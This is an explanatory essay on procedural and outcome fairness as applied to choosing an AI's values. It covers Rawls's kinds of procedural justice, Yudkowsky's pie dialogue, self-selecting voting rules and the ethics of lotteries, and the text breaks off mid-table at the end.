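# Procedural and outcome-based fairness in choosing the values an AI should pursue

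## Fair procedures, fair outcomes and an AI's values

Procedural fairness and outcome fairness are two standards for judging a decision that affects several people. Procedural fairness depends on how people reach the decision, for example with equal votes, equal chances or a hearing for everyone. Outcome fairness depends on what each person ends up with, judged by a standard independent of how the result came about. Suppose three sisters draw lots for the one good bedroom. The draw is fair whoever wins, but if the winner spends ten months of the year at boarding school, her sisters may still think the result unfair.

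The distinction between fair procedures and fair outcomes is much older than artificial intelligence and comes from arguments about courts, elections, markets and property. It matters for AI because people disagree about what a powerful AI system should aim at. Somebody has to settle that disagreement by some method, and the method and its result can each be fair or unfair.

### Why someone has to choose

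Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask users of its Claude models what they most wanted from AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. Claude sorted each person's main wish into one of nine groups. The largest group, doing better work, accounted for only 18.8% of people. Personal growth or healing accounted for 13.7%, help with running one's life for 13.5%, and solving society's problems for 9.4%.

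These people had all chosen to use Claude, so they do not represent humanity. Their different wishes also need not conflict, since one system can tidy one person's calendar and teach another trigonometry. The harder disagreements are about values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, lists several things an AI might serve, including everyone's interests with extra weight for the worst off, human virtues such as compassion and wisdom, and the bonds that hold a community together. Systems built to serve different things on this list would sometimes act differently. Gabriel adds that finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem. Evidence and argument would not persuade all reasonable people, so whoever built the theory into a powerful machine would be imposing it on the rest. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to decide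 which principles an AI should follow, without trying to settle which principles are true.

At present, developers decide which values their AI should pursue. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), AI companies train their models on policies they write themselves; OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried public deliberation about values, but neither has fully built the results into its models. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use.

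Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a developer cannot avoid the choice of an AI's values by letting everyone choose them or by having the AI learn them from people at large. Society has no single collective view for a machine to find. It has many, depending on whom one asks, how one asks them and how one combines the answers, and the designer must decide all of this before the process can start. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A process can change who takes part in it, but only through the decisions of those it began with.

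### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

Discussions of how far a method can justify its results usually start with a classification by the American philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice, and gives an example of each.

Dividing a cake can illustrate perfect procedural justice. Several people want to share a cake, and all accept that equal slices would be fair. One of them cuts, the others pick their slices, and the cutter takes whatever remains. Since the cutter can expect the smallest slice, a cutter who wants as much cake as possible and has a steady hand will cut equally. This is perfect procedural justice because people can state the right result (equal slices) in advance, and the procedure is sure to produce it. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

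A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. Here too there is a standard that does not depend on the procedure: the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no set of rules always achieves this. A court can follow the law exactly, with nobody at fault, and still convict an innocent person. Lawmakers can only look for rules of evidence and procedure that usually produce the right verdict.

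Rawls illustrates pure procedural justice with gambling. Suppose four friends start with $25 each and make a series of fair bets, meaning that nobody cheats, everyone plays voluntarily and no bet has an expected gain for either side. If one of them ends up with all $100, that outcome is fair, or at least not unfair, because the betting was fair. The same would be true of any other division of the money, since there is no separate standard for which division is right.

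Fair bets make the resulting distribution of money fair only if the players actually make them. Rawls insists on this because almost any distribution could have come out of some series of fair bets. A thief who empties four players' wallets cannot justify the result by pointing out that the dice might have left one person with everything anyway.

The classification depends on whether there is an independent standard of the right result, meaning one that people can apply without knowing what the procedure produced. Where there is a standard, the procedure is a means, and people can judge it by how often it succeeds. Where there is none, the procedure alone determines which result is right. *Procedural justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) describes this as a difference in direction, since just results make the procedure just in the cake and trial examples, while the just procedure makes the result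 just in a fair lottery. One practical test is whether someone could sensibly complain that "you followed every rule and still got it wrong", as a wrongly convicted prisoner could but a gambler who lost fairly could not.

People who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether to judge an outcome by an independent standard or by the procedure that produced it. Rawls's example is the distribution of income. Utilitarians judge every distribution by the total satisfaction it produces, so they see a country's economic institutions as an imperfect procedure for reaching the best total. Rawls would treat whatever shares a just system of institutions produces as just, within a certain range.

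A vote on an AI's values raises the same doubt. Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting the public: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd tends to be wiser than an individual. The second reason is circular unless there is some idea of a better answer that does not itself come from the crowd. Someone who relies on it is treating the vote like a trial, as a fallible way of finding the right answer, while someone who thinks that no answer is correct before the vote is treating it more like the fair bets.

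Procedural fairness can matter even where an independent standard exists, which makes it a wider idea than pure procedural justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes a trial that reaches the correct verdict but denies the accused a proper chance to speak, or forces them to reveal humiliating personal details. The accused still has a valid complaint about how they were treated. Psychologists have found that in many settings people care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about how they fare in the end.

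### The main standards

People who judge outcomes need a standard, and they have several to choose from. Suppose three households together harvest 90 sacks of grain.

- Equal shares: each household gets 30 sacks.
- Need: a household with more mouths to feed, or with someone ill, gets more.
- Desert: the household that worked hardest gets the most.
- Greatest total welfare: the sacks go wherever they add most to the sum of everyone's well-being, however uneven the shares turn out.
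- Priority to the worst off: the best arrangement is the one in which the lowest position is as high as possible.

Priority to the worst off is easy to confuse with equality, but the two can favour different choices. If a bonus for the hardest workers would raise the harvest to 120 sacks, the households might get 50, 35 and 35. Priority to the worst off favours the bonus because the smallest share rises from 30 to 35, but strict equality does not because the shares would be unequal. Rawls's version of this priority, the difference principle, applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to the division of a single harvest.

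The main procedural standards concern what happens before anyone receives anything.

- Equal say: everyone whom the decision affects has the same vote, or the same opportunity to speak.
- Impartiality: those who decide apply one rule to all like cases and favour nobody.
- Consent: a result is fair if the people concerned agreed to it freely.
- Equal chances: each person has the same probability of getting the good, as when a coin toss settles which team bats first.

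A theory of justice can be based entirely on consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick holds that a distribution is just if everyone came by their holdings legitimately, through a just first acquisition or through voluntary exchange or gift from someone entitled to them. On his view, how equal the shares are is irrelevant. Rawls's original position uses hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if they did not know who they were going to be.

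Current writing about AI uses both procedural and outcome standards, often calling both "fairness". Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found "justice and fairness" among five widely shared themes, and warns that people who agree on the word may disagree about whether it covers only processes or also who gains and who loses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) shows how an AI system used in hiring can meet one kind of standard and fail the other. It might recommend applicants from every group at the same rate but give them no way to correct mistakes about themselves, or its process might be open and easy to use while one group keeps doing badly for years.

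The debate about choosing an AI's values is split in the same way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a view close to Gabriel's, on which people need not agree about values so long as they accept the procedure for settling them as legitimate. It replies that a fair process would still leave other sources of misalignment in place. *Position* (2026) objects that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past, so a legitimate process does not guarantee a good outcome. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a model trained to please a pool of human raters is aligned with that procedure, which leaves open whether it is also just. The last two objections depend on our being able to recognise a bad result independently of how it arose, which in Rawls's terms would make choosing an AI's values more like a trial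 than a gamble.

### Three decisions inside every method

Any method that draws an AI's values from people involves deciding who counts, how to find out what they want, and how to combine their wishes into one instruction. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

Baum uses a self-driving car to illustrate standing, the question of whose values count. According to one study, a car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how its makers program it to drive. A car that learns its style from its passengers will tend to hurry, because they save time while the pollution also affects people outside the car, who had no vote. The same question arises for children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), for people not yet born, and for animals.

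What a person wants is hard to measure because people don't have one consistent set of wishes. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from watching her drive will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. Across 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the estimated yearly rates ran from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing, and part of that spread came from the method of measurement. Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI might track in a person: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, interests, and moral values. These can conflict, as when King Midas's instructions were followed exactly but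 the result was not in his interest.

Aggregating preferences is difficult even when everybody's wishes are clear. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no winner. Counting the strength of preferences may break the cycle, but then somebody has to compare how strongly different people want things. Some methods give people different weights without anyone having thought about what the weights should be. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, which in effect gave the most weight to the people who wrote most often, and they taught it obscenities.

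None of the three is merely technical. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, as Seth Baum does, that collecting and combining people's judgments only moves the moral question into the design of the procedure, where it may be harder to see.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more as they wish to be. Yudkowsky illustrates "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense his volition is for box B all along. Fred lacks only one fact here, but on a question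 such as how a powerful AI should behave, he might need years of learning and might then reach any of several answers. Yudkowsky's reason for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is partly procedural: the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He grants, however, that they would still choose the starting point, because they must write the first definition of volition before anything can improve on it.

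## Three people and a pie: can a procedure define fairness?

Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008) is a short dialogue in which the dispute over independent standards arises in a simple case. Xannon, Yancy and Zaire meet by chance in a forest and find a pie. All three say they want to divide it fairly. Yancy thinks that fair means a third each. Zaire claims half because he is hungry, with a quarter for each of the others. Xannon would also like thirds, but thinks the three should first settle what "fair" means, by a method that gives equal weight to what each of them wants.

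In Rawls's terms, Yancy has an independent standard of fairness, while Xannon hopes a procedure alone will be enough. Zaire soon doubts that there is a fact about what is fair, because he thinks people use the word "fair" to get more pie. He wants half, and Yancy wants him to have a third.

### Averaging three opinions

Xannon proposes to average the three divisions. Xannon and Yancy would each give Zaire 1/3, and Zaire would give himself 1/2, so he gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) ÷ 3 = 14/36, or about 39% of the pie. Xannon and Yancy each get (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 3 = 11/36, or about 31%.

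Yancy objects that this counts Zaire's wishes twice, since an equal split already gives them the same weight as everyone else's. Yancy also objects that it rewards Zaire for being selfish, and this is correct. Each proposal makes up a third of the average, so anyone who claims an extra slice gets a third of that slice, whatever the others propose, and a person who cares only about getting pie does best by claiming the whole pie.

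| Who claims what | Xannon | Yancy | Zaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire claims half, the others propose thirds | 11/36 | 11/36 | 14/36 |
| Zaire claims the whole pie, the others propose thirds | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| Xannon and Zaire each claim the whole pie, Yancy proposes thirds | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| All three claim the whole pie | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If Xannon and Yancy match whatever Zaire claims for himself, the average always comes back to a third each. One reader of the dialogue saw this as an argument for equal shares, but it happens only because everyone exaggerates equally. By then the proposals no longer show what anyone thinks is fair, and a person who keeps answering honestly ends up with a ninth of the pie.

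A possible repair is to ask each person only how the other two should share, so that nobody's answer affects their own slice. Some methods do this and also carry out any division on which all the answers agree, but they exist only for four or more people. To see why three people can't have one, suppose Xannon says that Yancy deserves twice as much as Zaire, Yancy says that Zaire deserves twice as much as Xannon, and Zaire says that Xannon deserves twice as much as Yancy. Yancy's and Zaire's answers together imply that Xannon, Yancy and Zaire should share the pie 2 : 1 : 4. If Xannon had said that Zaire deserves four times as much as Yancy, all three answers would have agreed on that division, and Xannon would have received 2/7. Xannon's answer can't affect Xannon's slice, so Xannon must also get 2/7 with the original answer. The same reasoning gives Yancy and Zaire 2/7 each, which leaves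 a seventh of the pie unassigned.

Zaire also objects to the average, because it gives Xannon's opinion about fairness twice the weight of his own. Weighting the two opinions equally, instead of the three people, would raise Zaire's share to 5/12, about 42%. He adds that his theory is a hundred times as good as Xannon's, and weighting the opinions accordingly would give him almost exactly half. The three would need another procedure to choose among these weightings, and they could disagree about that one too. Averaging again with equal weight for each person would assume what Zaire disputes. Yancy calls this regress "passing the recursive buck" and wants to avoid starting it. Yancy says that what is fair is a separate question from whether anyone accepts it.

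### A society in which nobody objects

Yancy also argues that people can unanimously agree on something unfair. Suppose two of the three are men, and all three grew up believing that men should get twice as much pie as women. Each would propose 2/5 for each man and 1/5 for the woman, and Xannon's average would give the same split. Xannon asks how a society can be unfair if nobody in it claims an injury. Yancy answers with a harsher example, in which men sell women like farm animals and it has not occurred to anyone that things could be different. If fairness were agreement, that society would be fair until somebody imagined an alternative, and would then become unfair although nobody's treatment had changed.

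This seems to rule out defining fairness as actual agreement. A defender of procedures can appeal instead to hypothetical agreement, meaning what the women would accept if they knew of other ways to live and were free to refuse. Rawls's original position relies on this kind of agreement, and coherent extrapolated volition is similar. The reasons for requiring knowledge and freedom need not be about outcomes, since a vote is procedurally flawed if half the voters have never heard of the alternative. But the society's actual agreement can't supply those reasons, because everyone there agrees that nothing needs adding.

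Xannon also argues that the point of fairness is to let people agree on a division instead of fighting over it, and that humans would hardly have evolved to appeal to morality if the appeals had no effect. If Xannon passes a dark alley where a murderer is attacking someone, Xannon will side with the victim, so the victim can win over a third person in a way that the murderer can't. Yancy replies that the victim is in the right even if nobody passes. Many different rules could also prevent fights, and even a rule giving men double portions would keep the peace among people who all believed in it.

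Zaire thinks people appeal to morality when they have lost a fight. When two monkeys want one banana, one gets it and the other "will cry morality". On this view, whoever gets to form the committee that decides what is fair has in effect already won. Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites studies in which voters, in many real cases, preferred whichever voting rule helped their favourite candidate, and notes that specialists cannot agree on the best rule either. But a word can still have meaning when people use it selfishly. Yancy, who wanted to give Zaire a third of the pie, points out that this is very different from seizing all of it.

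### Hunger, antidotes and owners

Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue tested Yancy's position by changing the story.

- Need: nobody thinks that every person on Earth should get an equal portion of insulin, because diabetics need it and others do not.
- The only antidote: if all three are poisoned and only a whole pie can cure one person, equal slices kill everyone. If only one of them is poisoned, it is hard to see why the other two should get any.
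- Prior ownership: a fresh pie in a forest has a baker somewhere nearby. Perhaps Zaire's wife left it for him, with a label under the plate.
- Who counts: Zaire may have brought a dog and claim a share for it. If he could split himself in two, each half could collect a quarter of the pie, and the halves could then merge and own half of it.

The examples of need, poison and ownership don't refute equal thirds in the original story, because each adds a reason for someone to get a larger share. One reader argued that thirds are fair if none of the three has a good argument for getting more. That supports Yancy's answer, but "fair" cannot simply mean "equal", as Yancy defines it, if equal shares are fair only between people with equal claims. Someone then has to decide which facts create a claim. Zaire cited his hunger, and other readers suggested body weight and metabolic rate.

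The cases of the dog and the divided Zaire are harder, because they cause trouble even for people who accept strict equality. They have to decide how many sharers there are before they can cut the pie into equal shares. This is a small version of what Seth Baum calls the problem of standing.

### Is equal division arbitrary?

Yudkowsky had not expected readers to take Zaire's side. In a follow-up post, he explained that the character was originally called Dennis and demanded the whole pie out of greed. He granted that dividing a pie can get complicated, for instance when people differ in their taste for crust and filling. He argued only that some demands are too great to be fair, whoever makes them and however long they argue. Dennis might say that the fair way to settle the dispute is to let him dictate everything, and then dictate that he gets the pie. The others may be unable to persuade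 him, but they need not agree that this division is fair.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for listening to someone else's view of what is fair. The other person may have spotted a mistake, as when an honest friend points out that 19 × 103 is 1957, not 1947. Or the listener may be making a concession and expecting one in return. Neither is a reason to give up everything for nothing. Dennis can expect an equal slice, and an equal hearing in an argument about slices, but he isn't entitled to the whole pie at any level of the argument.

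This establishes only a limit on Dennis's share, which is less than Yancy wanted to show. Equal treatment in dividing the pie gives each person a third. Equal treatment in deciding how to divide it might instead give Xannon's average, under which Dennis would get 5/9 if he claimed the whole pie. Both methods are symmetrical, and neither gives him the whole pie. Choosing thirds over 5/9 requires a further argument, such as Yancy's complaint that averaging rewards selfishness.

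The follow-up also argues that defining "fair" as "what everyone agrees is fair" gives the word no content. Yudkowsky returned to this point in 2012 in *By Which It May Be Judged*, where he compared such a definition to defining "fzeem" as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. People can discuss numbers only because they already have something like 0, 1, 2 in mind, and he thinks the idea of equal division likewise determines what they are talking about when they discuss fairness. The 2012 version also addresses some of the readers' objections by specifying that the three people spot the pie at exactly the same moment, on unclaimed land, and that nobody baked it. It adds that if there is only enough pie to keep one of them alive, slicing it equally is a mistake, and they should flip a three-sided coin.

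The charge of circularity applies to defining fairness as "what everyone judges to be fair", but not to defining it as "whatever division everyone freely accepts". People can accept a division without first judging whether it is fair, and anyone can check whether they accept it. The objection to this second definition is the example of the society in which women accept half portions. Yancy therefore needs both arguments to answer both versions of Xannon's idea.

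In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2013) agrees that a third each is fair but rejects Yudkowsky's wider claim that moral judgment is "logic all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thinks that in ethics these come from the biology of conscious social animals. Zaire could accept either account and still want half the pie. Yudkowsky treats "why be fair?" as a separate question, so his defence shows at most that equal thirds are not arbitrary for people who are trying to be fair.

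### Does political philosophy already have an answer?

Paul Gowder, a political theorist, complained in the comments on the dialogue that a huge literature on procedural fairness already existed. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing for people who asked whom his planned "Friendly" AI would be friendly to, and who would decide. He feared that much political philosophy was "written for humans by humans", and asked how it would help someone decide what to put into a superintelligence that can work out moral questions only when given an exact specification of what to compute.

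Gowder suggested, among other things, an ideal democracy. Yudkowsky saw a resemblance to his own proposal for extrapolating what humanity would want, and Gowder agreed but thought the justification was different. Gowder wanted the process to respond to good reasons, not merely predict what people would decide. Yudkowsky asked which reasons, since for every possible mind that takes some fact as a reason to value a thing, there is another that takes it as a reason against. The order in which people hear arguments might also change what they conclude. Gowder answered that either some order is justifiably the right one, or a society has to settle the matter politically, by what it accepts at the time. Yudkowsky then imagined that 98% of humans chose the same order and called it uniquely correct. He asked whether that would make it the rational order, and what procedure would decide this if Gowder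 would not.

Gowder was right that political philosophers have long studied whether people who disagree about substance can agree on a procedure, though he did not claim they had settled the question. He and Yudkowsky both thought the regress had to end somewhere. Gowder was willing to end it with what a society accepts, but that is a poor place to stop in Yancy's example of a society where the women do not protest. Yudkowsky would end it with a specification that somebody writes, and Zaire would ask who gets to write it.

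### Voting rules that choose themselves

The regress might end with a procedure that selects itself. If a group used a voting rule to choose among voting rules, and the rule picked itself, the group might not need a further rule to justify it. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems*, worked out which rules can pass this test. He assumed that voters know one another's preferences and care only about results, so they rank voting rules by the alternative each would pick. A rule is self-selective in a given case if it picks itself when the voters use it to choose from a list of rules. Voters are indifferent between rules that pick the same alternative, and the rule only has to pick itself under one way of breaking those ties.

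Passing the test once is easy. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters and four alternatives.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Plurality voting picks d, which has the most first places. A runoff between the top two, d and c, picks c by 13 votes to 6. The Borda count, which here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, picks a with 36 points to b's 33. A Condorcet rule picks any alternative that beats every other in a two-way vote. Here that is b, though it beats a and c by only 10 votes to 9. The four rules pick four different winners. If the same people vote on the rules, they rank each rule as they ranked the alternative it picks, so every rule picks itself and the vote doesn't help them choose among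 the rules.

The result can change with the list of rival rules. Suppose the first two voters rank five alternatives a, b, c, d, e and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count picks b. A dictatorship that always follows the first voter picks a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so if they use a Borda count to choose between the two rules, the dictatorship wins.

Koray's theorem is about rules that always pass, whatever the voters' rankings and whatever finite list of rivals they face. It assumes:

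- at least three alternatives;
- neutrality, meaning that the rule treats all alternatives alike, whatever their names;
- unanimity, meaning that if everyone ranks the same alternative first, the rule picks it.

Under these conditions, a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

The reason is that removing losing alternatives can't change a self-selecting rule's choice. Suppose the rule picks a, and is listed with rival rules that each pick one of the other alternatives. The voters rank these rules exactly as they rank the alternatives, and the rule has to pick itself. It must still pick itself when some rivals are removed, which amounts to still picking a when some of the losing alternatives are removed. But in the earlier example, the three voters' majority preferences run in a circle, with A beating B,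 B beating C and C beating A. If a rule that follows the majority between two alternatives first picks A, it has to switch to C when B is removed. The same problem arises if it first picks B or C. Koray showed that a rule that passes every test must meet the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and only dictatorships meet them.

Self-endorsement can stop the regress, but it isn't evidence that a procedure is fair. If Dennis dictates that the fair method is for him to dictate, his procedure is perfectly self-consistent.

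Koray and Slinko think the test is too strong, because it tests a rule against ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They allow only efficient rules, which never pick an alternative if everyone prefers another. If there are at least three voters, and the list of efficient rivals includes at least one rule that picks each efficient alternative, one new kind of self-selective rule appears besides dictatorship. It picks the efficient alternative that a particular voter likes least, which is not what Xannon was looking for. The result still assumes that voters care only about outcomes. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy that instead lets people value rules for their own sake, so someone might reject a dictatorship even if it gave them what they wanted.

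### Majority rules that nobody votes to change

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) sets an easier test. A rule passes if the people using it would not repeal it under its own terms, even if it doesn't beat every rival.

In their model, *n* people with one vote each will decide whether to keep the status quo or make a change. A rule is a number *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* people vote for it. When they choose the rule, people do not yet know which side they will be on, but each has a known probability of favouring the change, independent of the others. Each person wants to maximise their chance of being on the winning side. A rule *s* is self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than *s* people would prefer that rule to *s*.

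If everyone is equally likely to favour change, simple majority rule is self-stable. It is the only self-stable rule when the number of voters is odd, but when the number is even, a threshold of exactly half is self-stable too. This holds however likely people are to favour change. Even people who each have only a 1% chance of wanting change prefer majority rule, because in any split of the votes each is more likely to be in the larger camp.

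When voters differ in how likely they are to favour change, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, three of whom have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, while the other two have 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. Everyone wants to move away from 1 and from 5. At 4, four people vote to lower the threshold to 3. At 3, three people vote to lower it to 2. At 2, the other two voters have enough votes to raise it to 3 again, so the group can alternate between 2 and 3 forever. This can happen only when the voters have at least three different probabilities, since a group with only two always has at least one self-stable rule.

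Most constitutions avoid such cycles by making the rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary business, with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable for every group in their model. A two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always enough, because in one of their examples 11 people in a group of 16, just over two thirds, would vote to lower the threshold for ordinary business below a majority. California did the opposite with school bonds. They needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000, a proposition that won 53.4% of the vote lowered it to 55%.

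Later work has varied the assumptions. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Azrieli and Kim found self-stable rules among those that give voters different weights. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) shows that some rules last only if indifferent voters side with the status quo. Limiting which rules people can choose from can also make a stable choice possible. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) finds that when people choose a redistribution rule by majority vote, some families of rules always contain one that no majority would do better to replace, though someone has to choose the family before the vote.

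Barberà and Jackson say that they explain which constitutions last, not which are better. Suppose the three people in the forest adopt simple majority rule and require unanimity to amend it. Xannon and Yancy can vote themselves half the pie each, and Zaire, who gets nothing, cannot change the rule without their consent.

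## Tossing a coin for a good that cannot be shared

The three people in the forest could cut their pie, but some goods cannot be divided, and the only way to give everyone the same share of those is to give nobody anything. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, Ada and Ben, who are equally ill, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. Many people would say that the hospital should toss a coin. It is surprisingly hard to say why, because the toss does not make the result more equal. One patient gets the kidney and the other goes without, just as if the hospital had given it to Ada without tossing a coin.

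### Diamond's example and Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Peter Diamond turned this puzzle into an objection to judging policies by total welfare. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he compared giving a good to one person for certain with tossing a coin for it. If a patient's welfare is 1 with the kidney and 0 without, total welfare is 1 when Ada gets the kidney for certain. It is also 1 however a coin toss lands, so both policies have the same expected total. Anyone who looks only at expected totals must therefore be indifferent between them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person "a fair shake".

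Diamond's target was a theorem that another economist, John Harsanyi, had proved in 1955. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory, so they rank lotteries by the average utility each would bring them.
- Society's preferences, or those of whoever chooses on its behalf, obey the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

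None of these assumptions involves adding up welfare, but together they imply that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, possibly plus a constant. By the third assumption, the social value of a lottery can depend only on each person's expected utility. Now mix two lotteries half and half. Each person's expected utility is then midway between what the two lotteries offered, and by the second assumption so is the social value. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any other proportion, and a function that averages in this way must be a weighted sum, plus any constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving Ada and Ben equal weight requires a further assumption and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

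Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies the same theorem to a single person who cares about several measures of an algorithm's fairness and accuracy. Kinney concludes that this person should score algorithms by a weighted sum of utilities, one for each measure. Here too, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which have to come from moral argument.

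Diamond used the example to challenge the second assumption. One of the axioms, independence, implies that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The hospital has no reason to favour one patient, so giving the kidney to Ada is as good as giving it to Ben. It follows that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ada. Diamond accepted the axiom for a person choosing on their own behalf, who may care only about where they end up, but thought that a society could reasonably also care about how it makes the choice.

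Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. This alone won't persuade anyone who sees nothing irrational in preferring the toss. A better argument comes from what happens after the coin lands. Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, recall the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses asks for another toss. The mother preferred tossing to simply giving the treat to the other child, which is what she now has to do. If nothing matters except who gets the treat, the child has a point, and the same argument will apply after every toss. The mother answers that the child has already had a chance.

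That is a sensible answer, but it means that the past matters. A defender of Harsanyi can then say that Ben going without after a fair toss is a different and better outcome than Ben going without because the hospital passed him over. Once the outcomes include this difference, preferring the toss no longer breaks the independence axiom, and the theorem still holds. But "utility" now has to cover how people were treated as well as what they got. And if any counterexample to the axiom can be avoided by redescribing the outcomes, the axiom rules out very little.

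### Broome on claims

In his 1990 article *Fairness*, the philosopher John Broome tries to explain why it is unfair to give the kidney straight to Ada. He distinguishes claims, which are reasons owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving someone a good. Broome imagines that somebody has to go on a mission so dangerous that they will probably die. One candidate has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed but don't improve her chance of surviving. Her talents are a good reason to send her, but her claim to be spared is as strong as anyone else's. Sending her may be the best thing to do and still be unfair to her.

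Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should be satisfied equally, and a weaker claim should get less than a stronger one but still get something. Fairness depends only on how people are treated relative to each other, so if the hospital threw the kidney away, it would treat Ada and Ben perfectly fairly and do something terrible. Broome can accept this because he thinks fairness is one consideration among several, and here the good of saving a patient easily outweighs it.

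When the hospital gives the kidney to Ada, it satisfies her claim completely but does not satisfy Ben's equally strong claim at all. A coin toss gives each patient an equal chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls a surrogate satisfaction of their claims. This is only partly fair, since one patient still goes without, but it is fairer than giving Ben no chance.

Unequal claims complicate the account. Suppose Ada's claim is twice as strong as Ben's. Proportional chances would be 2/3 for her and 1/3 for him. But then Ben would get the whole good one time in three, which is a less fair result than Ada getting it. A lottery with fairer chances can therefore produce the less fair result, and Broome thinks lotteries are appropriate mainly when claims are equal or nearly so.

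### Is a chance something people receive?

If a chance partly satisfies a claim, the coin toss looks like a case of outcome fairness in which chances are what is distributed. There would be an independent standard (equal chances for equal claims), and a fair coin would meet it every time, much as the cake-cutting rule produces equal slices. One can also consider the toss fair simply because of how it selects a winner. The result doesn't depend on anything about the patients, so nobody's favouritism can affect it.

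These explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose the coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side when the patients call heads and tails. Nobody has favoured either patient, yet one of them had only a 10% chance, and if the hospital owes them equal chances, that patient has received too little. Or suppose a surgeon secretly tosses a fair coin and then tells Ben that Ada was chosen because she is a better person. Ben had a 50% chance, but the surgeon still treated him badly.

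Surveys suggest that people disagree about this. The economists Eliaz and Rubinstein asked people to compare the fairness of six pairs of random procedures that seemed equivalent. About 31% consistently judged both procedures in a pair equally fair, as one would expect if they cared only about equal chances. Another 30% or so consistently ranked one procedure above the other on intuitive grounds.

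In *Rituals of reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) ran two experiments in which people chose how to allocate a reward that only half of them could get. They could choose an open lottery or a procedure that was just as unpredictable and had the same success rate, but wasn't explicitly random. People tended to avoid the lottery, particularly when the alternative looked like a reward for merit. One experiment used a representative sample of 600 US residents. The participants evidently wanted more than equal chances, but they may not have been seeking fairness, since a winner may simply enjoy feeling that they earned the prize.

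### Equal prospects against equal results

A coin toss gives Ada and Ben equal prospects before the coin lands (equality ex ante) but leaves them unequal once the result is known (ex post). With only one kidney, the hospital could make them equal ex post only by wasting it. When there are more options, the two kinds of equality can favour opposite choices. The two lotteries below show each person's welfare, with Ada's first.

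| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Shared luck | 8, 6 | 4, 2 | 6, 4 |

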